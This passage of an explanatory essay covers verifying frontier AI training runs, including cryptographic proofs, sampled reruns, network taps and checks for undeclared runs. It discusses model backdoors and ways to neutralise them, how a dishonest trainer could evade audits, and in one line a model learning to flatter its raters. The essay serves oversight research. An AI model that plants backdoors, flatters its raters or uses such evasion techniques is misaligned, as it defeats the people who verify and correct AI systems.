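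A trainer who can edit the model could make it immune to further training. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this by having three copies of a network vote on the answer. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy, so the majority stays the same. This makes the gradient zero for every weight, so gradient descent changes nothing. A proof of training makes this trick much harder, because training an agreed, ordinary architecture wouldn't produce three copies and a vote.

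Another method leaves the weights unchanged, runs the model on several copies of the input with random noise added to each, and averages the outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this neutralises triggers that change the input by much less than the noise does. More noise protects against larger triggers but reduces accuracy, and an attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a larger trigger. Averaging also does nothing against the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, because it makes similar inputs produce similar outputs and does not stop their key from making different inputs do so.

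Any treatment that changes the weights also changes the model's hash, so the original proof no longer covers the treated model. A dishonest trainer could plant a backdoor during the treatment. The trainer therefore has to include the treatment in the specification and prove those steps too.

### Unwanted behaviour from honest training

A model can also behave badly when nobody has tampered with anything. A loan classifier trained on past decisions will learn the prejudices in those decisions. A model trained to earn high ratings may learn to flatter the people who give them. In both cases, every gradient is correct and the proof is valid.

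The prescribed run itself produces the behaviour, so better randomness and stricter commitments can't prevent it. Developers have to look for it by testing the model and studying how it works. If they find it, they have to change the data or the objective and train again, and the new run needs a new proof.

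## Could a frontier training run be verified?

Nobody could prove every step of a frontier training run today. Most proofs of complete gradient steps have been for networks with up to about ten million weights, while frontier models have hundreds of billions or more. Checking a sample of the steps is much more realistic. The main disagreement is whether the verifier should rerun those steps in a specially secured data centre or receive cryptographic proofs of them.

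### Why the cost looked prohibitive

Yonadav Shavit judged in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that cryptographic proofs couldn't efficiently cover long sequences of updates to models with billions of weights. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), Peigné, Nguyen and Wang quote this judgement, then argue that a different design could avoid the limitation. They also cite Baker and colleagues' objections that a zero-knowledge proof would have an overhead of about 500,000 times and would reveal the model's architecture.

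Peigné and colleagues don't give the derivation of the 500,000 figure, which is well above the slowdowns of about 1,000 times for VeriLoRA and at least 10,000 times for Kaizen. The difference hardly matters for a frontier run, because if training costs $100 million, a thousandfold overhead means $100 billion and a 500,000-fold overhead $50 trillion.

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify an international agreement, none of which depends on a zero-knowledge proof of training. Three are technical: security features in AI chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

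Whichever methods states choose, they have to establish four things:

- The declared training runs happened as described.
- Those runs complied with the rules.
- Known data centres did no other large-scale AI work.
- Nobody has a large hidden data centre.

A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks.

### Rerunning samples in a shared data centre

Baker and colleagues suggest checking the declared runs in a small data centre that both sides trust. The trainer brings in its data, code and checkpoints, and the computers rerun randomly chosen segments. The verifier supplies, guards and operates the computers. The trainer controls what leaves the building, so it can block radio signals, search the operators on their way out, and limit the results to a short message such as "pass" or "fail".

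The main attraction is the low cost. Peigné and colleagues use Meta's 405-billion-parameter language model, Llama 3.1, as their example, with a training budget of $100 million and 100,000 steps. The average step costs $1,000, so rerunning 100 random steps would cost about $100,000, plus the building and its security. If each GPU performs 400 trillion operations per second, 1,024 of them could repeat one step in about 15 minutes. The rerun also checks every number in the step and works for any architecture without anyone writing new equations.

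*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes partial reruns for similar reasons, but calls the shared infrastructure they need "a tall order". It argues that states can often make up for missing technology by granting more physical access, for example to inspectors. That makes the approach easier to start with, but only if governments will let foreign inspectors in.

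The verifier may need the same type of chip in the shared data centre to reproduce the trainer's rounding exactly, but it may suspect that a rival state's chips contain hidden functions. Baker and colleagues suggest also converting the trainer's code to run on chips that the verifier trusts. A tampered chip would then have to produce results close to the normal ones. But different chips round differently, so this comparison needs a tolerance, which a dishonest trainer could exploit.

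Reruns also have the same weaknesses as checkpoint logs. For example, someone can forge a record in which every segment passes. Baker and colleagues add tests against forgery, but acknowledge that these are heuristics with limited experimental support.

### Proving a sample without sharing the model

Peigné and colleagues want to avoid the shared data centre. In their design, the trainer keeps the model on its own machines and proves that selected numbers from the run are correct. They describe the following procedure:

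1. Before training, the trainer publishes a commitment to the specification, the dataset and the initial weights.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The trainer runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the specification.
3. During training, the trainer hashes six tables of intermediate values per layer at every step and adds the hashes to a public chain.
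4. Taps on the cables between machines independently hash the data that passes through them.
5. When training ends, the auditor signs the last hash in the chain. It then reveals a random seed, which it committed to before training and which selects the numbers to check.
6. The trainer reruns the selected computations and proves that the selected numbers match the published hashes and follow from their inputs.

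Without the taps, a trainer could invent a consistent record of computation that never took place. The auditor compares the trainer's hashes with what the machines sent each other.

In the last step, the trainer proves the floating-point arithmetic that the GPU performed, including its rounding. The usual shortcuts for proving matrix products need exact sums, so the trainer recalculates individual entries inside the proof. One entry of a matrix product in this model can require 16,384 multiplications, each with an addition, and Peigné and colleagues estimate that each such pair takes about 90 equations. A 2,048 × 16,384 table of results has 33.5 million entries, far too many to prove, so the design checks 4,605 chosen at random.

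The auditor sees only a hash of the specification, so the architecture stays secret. Normally this would let the trainer commit to a program that copies finished weights from the data file. The design reduces this risk by accepting only a fixed list of operations, such as matrix products, attention and standard optimisers. The auditor still can't judge whether the hidden specification is sensible.

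### Measurements and projections

The trainer's costs would rise by an estimated 2% to 10%. Only part of that estimate comes from measurements, which were made on a much smaller model.

| Item | Estimate for the 405-billion-parameter run | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100 GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Projected for an optimised program; a simpler one adds 1.6–3.3% |
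| Storing the weights of the last 100 steps | Under 0.1% | Calculated from a size of 81 TB |
| Proofs for the audit | About 0.33%, or $326,000 | Projected from an assumed proving speed |
| Working proof of concept | About 36 months | Projected, assuming coordinated progress on the open problems |

The slowdown from deterministic training grew with input length, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 8.2% at 8,192. The tests also left out tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's matrices among the GPUs in one machine and is common in frontier training. For large transfers within a machine, the better of the two deterministic settings that Peigné and colleagues found reduced bandwidth by 64%. They say this could add 6% to 10% to the time per step, although overlapping communication with computation might hide most of the added time. They propose writing special software to avoid the bandwidth loss.

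The storage figure is also optimistic. It covers the 16-bit weights but leaves out the optimiser state, which the trainer needs to repeat an update. If the auditor chooses which steps to check from the whole run after it ends, keeping the last 100 steps isn't enough, and keeping the weights from all 100,000 would take 81,000 TB. The trainer could instead save occasional checkpoints and recompute the steps between them, or the auditor could check each part of the run before the trainer deletes it. Peigné and colleagues describe both options, but checking during the run needs its own security analysis.

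Assuming a GPU can prove a million equations per second, a full-step proof would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. By the same estimate, rerunning the step would cost $1,000 and check all its numbers. The proof is not a more thorough check, but it provides secrecy and avoids the need for a shared data centre.

The $14,000 covers much less than a full step because the estimate assumes a batch of only 2,048 tokens. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Over 100,000 steps, that works out to about 156 million tokens per step, or 76,000 such batches. Proving each batch separately would cost about $1 billion for a single step. The auditor could instead spread its samples over the whole step, but would then be more likely to miss a small change.

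Peigné and colleagues describe their overhead as roughly five orders of magnitude below the earlier estimate. A drop from 500,000 times to a few percent is closer to seven, but the two figures aren't comparable because the first is for proving the training run, while the second is for recording the run and proving a tiny sample of it.

The estimate of 36 months, counted from June 2026, depends on 13 open problems. Three of them are critical:

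- Making the backward pass of attention deterministic without slowing it much.
- Working out which bytes on the network correspond to which numbers in the model.
- Proving the backward pass in floating-point arithmetic.

The taps also need work, because a 400-gigabit link carries 50 GB per second and NVIDIA's BlueField-3 network card can hash only about 10 GB per second. Still, 36 months is shorter than the six to ten years that Peigné and colleagues expect for custom verification chips. I would treat the 36 months as the time the project might take if nothing goes badly wrong.

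### What the samples would catch

If a fraction f of a table's entries are wrong, the chance of finding at least one with 4,605 random checks is 1 − (1 − f)⁴⁶⁰⁵.

| Share of wrong entries | Wrong entries in a table of 33.5 million | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 335,000 | All but certain (the chance of missing them is about 10⁻²⁰) |
| 0.1% | 33,500 | 99% |
| 0.01% | 3,350 | 37% |
| One in a million | 34 | 0.5% |

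To catch errors in one entry per million with 99% probability, the auditor would need about 4.6 million checks, a thousand times as many. The taps wouldn't expose the errors, because the trainer really did send the altered numbers over the network. Checks on later layers wouldn't either, because those layers correctly used the altered numbers as input.

The same weakness affects small amounts of undeclared data. Suppose a trainer replaces one of the 76,000 batches in a step and processes the replacement correctly. Only that input is false, so even an auditor who chose the right step and spread 4,605 checks over its inputs would miss the replacement about 94% of the time.

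An auditor who checks randomly chosen steps will usually miss a single bad one. Peigné and colleagues prove that 1,000 random steps would almost certainly include a bad step if 1% of all steps were bad. If only one step in 100,000 is bad, the chance of including it is 1%. Their $326,000 audit includes only ten full-step proofs, which have a 0.01% chance of covering a particular step. The other 10,600 proofs each cover a small part of some step. They fairly describe the result as "detection-grade" evidence.

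Hardware errors make the auditor's decision harder. Peigné and colleagues cite rates of one silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. At 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, the 405-billion-parameter run would take about 26 million GPU-hours and contain about 260 to 2,600 errors. An auditor who fully checked 1,000 of the 100,000 steps would expect to find roughly 3 to 26 errors in an honest run. If the rules allow a few mismatches, a dishonest trainer can pass off its own changes as hardware errors.

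The design is much better at verifying a limit on computation. To exceed a declared total by a wide margin, the trainer has to use a larger model, more data or more steps. Each leaves obvious evidence:

- **A larger model.** A wider model has weight tables of the wrong shape, and a deeper one doesn't match the declared chain of layers.
- **More data.** If the trainer uses ten times the declared data, nine out of ten inputs are missing from the committed dataset. Two random checks catch this with 99% probability. For 10% more data, it takes 49 checks.
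- **More steps.** Every step requires communication between machines, so the auditor can compare the number of exchanges with the number of declared steps.

Peigné and colleagues estimate that such an audit would cost only $15,000 to $25,000. However, their basic design doesn't establish where the initial weights came from. A trainer could start with a model it had already trained in secret and declare only the computation that followed. An agreed random seed for the initial weights would prevent this, but the design doesn't yet include rules for it.

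### Has anyone proved the backward pass?

Peigné and colleagues call a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of gradients, their riskiest open problem. If such a proof were impossible, they would have to redesign the whole method. They say that nobody has demonstrated one for a model with at least a million parameters.

This claim is wrong as stated, because Kaizen and zkDL have both proved complete training steps for networks with about ten million weights. The paper mentions zkDL. Elsewhere, Peigné and colleagues make the narrower claim that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. That is consistent with Kaizen, zkDL and VeriLoRA, which all use fixed-point numbers.

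The distinction affects how risky the project is. The fixed-point systems show that the backward pass can be written as equations and proved, so that part needs no new idea. No one has yet tested whether a proof can reproduce a GPU's floating-point results bit for bit with a reasonable amount of computation. Each type of chip adds and rounds numbers in its own way, so each would need its own equations, and engineers would first have to learn the chip's exact behaviour. Peigné and colleagues have set a sensible first target, which is to prove gradients for a million-parameter language model that match the GPU's exactly.

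### Mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning and several sites

The design covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many large models, such as Kimi K2, are now mixtures of experts. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. A small part of the network, the router, chooses which experts process each token. The trainer would have to commit to these choices at every step and prove that the chosen experts had the highest scores. The routing also determines what the machines send each other, so the auditor can't work out the expected network traffic from the specification alone.

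Reinforcement learning is harder to verify because the model generates its own training data. For example, a model might write eight solutions to a maths problem, which a program marks, and the update then makes the correct ones more likely. The dataset doesn't exist when the run starts, so the trainer can't commit to it in advance or shuffle it into a random order.

Peigné and colleagues suggest committing to the rules that produce the data. The specification would fix the random seeds and the method for choosing each word, so that the verifier could regenerate a solution from the weights at that step. This requires bit-for-bit reproducible text generation, because a tiny rounding difference can change one word, and all the text after it may then differ. A cryptographic proof would also have to cover generating the solutions. Because the weights change after every update, the proof couldn't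 reuse one commitment to the weights for millions of replies, as FlashProve does.

The verifier also has to check the reward. If a program marks the solutions, the trainer can include that program in the specification. If another model marks them, that model needs its own proof of training. Many methods also penalise the model for moving too far from an earlier version, so the trainer has to commit to that version too. Peigné and colleagues recommend starting with maths and programming tasks that a simple program can mark.

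Even a reproducible run could be designed to produce harmful data, and shuffling can't prevent that here. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the data-generating process doesn't enable attacks that rely on carefully ordered data, but leave open how.

When training spans several data centres, the auditor needs a tap on every connection, but different companies or governments may control parts of the network. The auditor also has to combine records from sites whose clocks disagree. Even at a single site, the taps capture only traffic between machines. They miss traffic between the GPUs inside a machine, which the auditor can't check unless the GPUs themselves can provide trustworthy records.

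### Runs that nobody declares

All these methods check a run that the trainer has declared. A trainer who wants to break an agreement could declare a small, harmless run and train the forbidden model on other chips.

In a known data centre, the verifier can try to account for all the computing time by adding up the time that the declared work should have taken and comparing the total with the time available. A data centre with 100,000 GPUs has 216 million GPU-hours available in 90 days. At 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, an undeclared run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 26 million GPU-hours, or 12% of the total, so the verifier's margin of error has to be well below 12% to detect it.

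That accuracy is hard to reach. Baker and colleagues note that a chip's useful output can range from less than 1% to around 90% of its maximum, depending on the work and the software. A trainer can therefore declare an inefficient program, run a faster version, and use the saved time for something else. Power sensors may reveal this, but the relationship between power and computation is complicated.

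*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests making large training runs physically impractical in data centres whose operators claim only to serve models. Groups of, for example, 128 chips would have fast connections within the group but very slow ones to the outside. Text could still get in and out, but the groups couldn't exchange gradients fast enough to train a large model together. Inspectors would need to check the cables but not see any code. This seems to me like one of the more practical ideas, though better methods for training over slow connections would weaken it.

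The same report recommends looking for hidden data centres by tracking AI chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for suspicious buildings, because several sites of a few thousand chips each could train a model together. Inspectors would still have to find the chips already sold. Satellite images can help, but may miss a data centre that is underground or disguised.

People may also reveal a secret run. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in the technical report for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 529 for Meta's Llama 3. Keeping so many people quiet is hard, especially if a treaty protects and rewards whistleblowers. But a government could use a small, closely watched team, and as AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer people will need to know about the run.

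### From reporting rules to trials

Existing rules require much less than any of these methods could provide. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ until its revocation in January 2025. According to Peigné and colleagues, developers reported their own computation under both. For such thresholds, the audit of model size, data and steps would be a large improvement, even without proof that the training was computed exactly right.

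Researchers are asking for trials before binding requirements. Baker and colleagues recommend voluntary pilot programmes with AI companies, then serious attempts to break the methods, and only then large-scale manufacturing. They mention one pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety evaluations on protected hardware. The pilot tested whether an outsider can evaluate a model without seeing its weights, which is useful for verification, but it didn't check how the model was trained.

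Gensyn designed the training run for its 1.61-billion-parameter model so that outsiders could check it. The run took about 4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly one ten-thousandth of the computation for Llama 3.1 405B. Gensyn also published its data and code, which frontier developers normally keep secret. A useful next trial would be a much larger run in which the developer keeps its data and code secret and an outside auditor chooses which steps to check.
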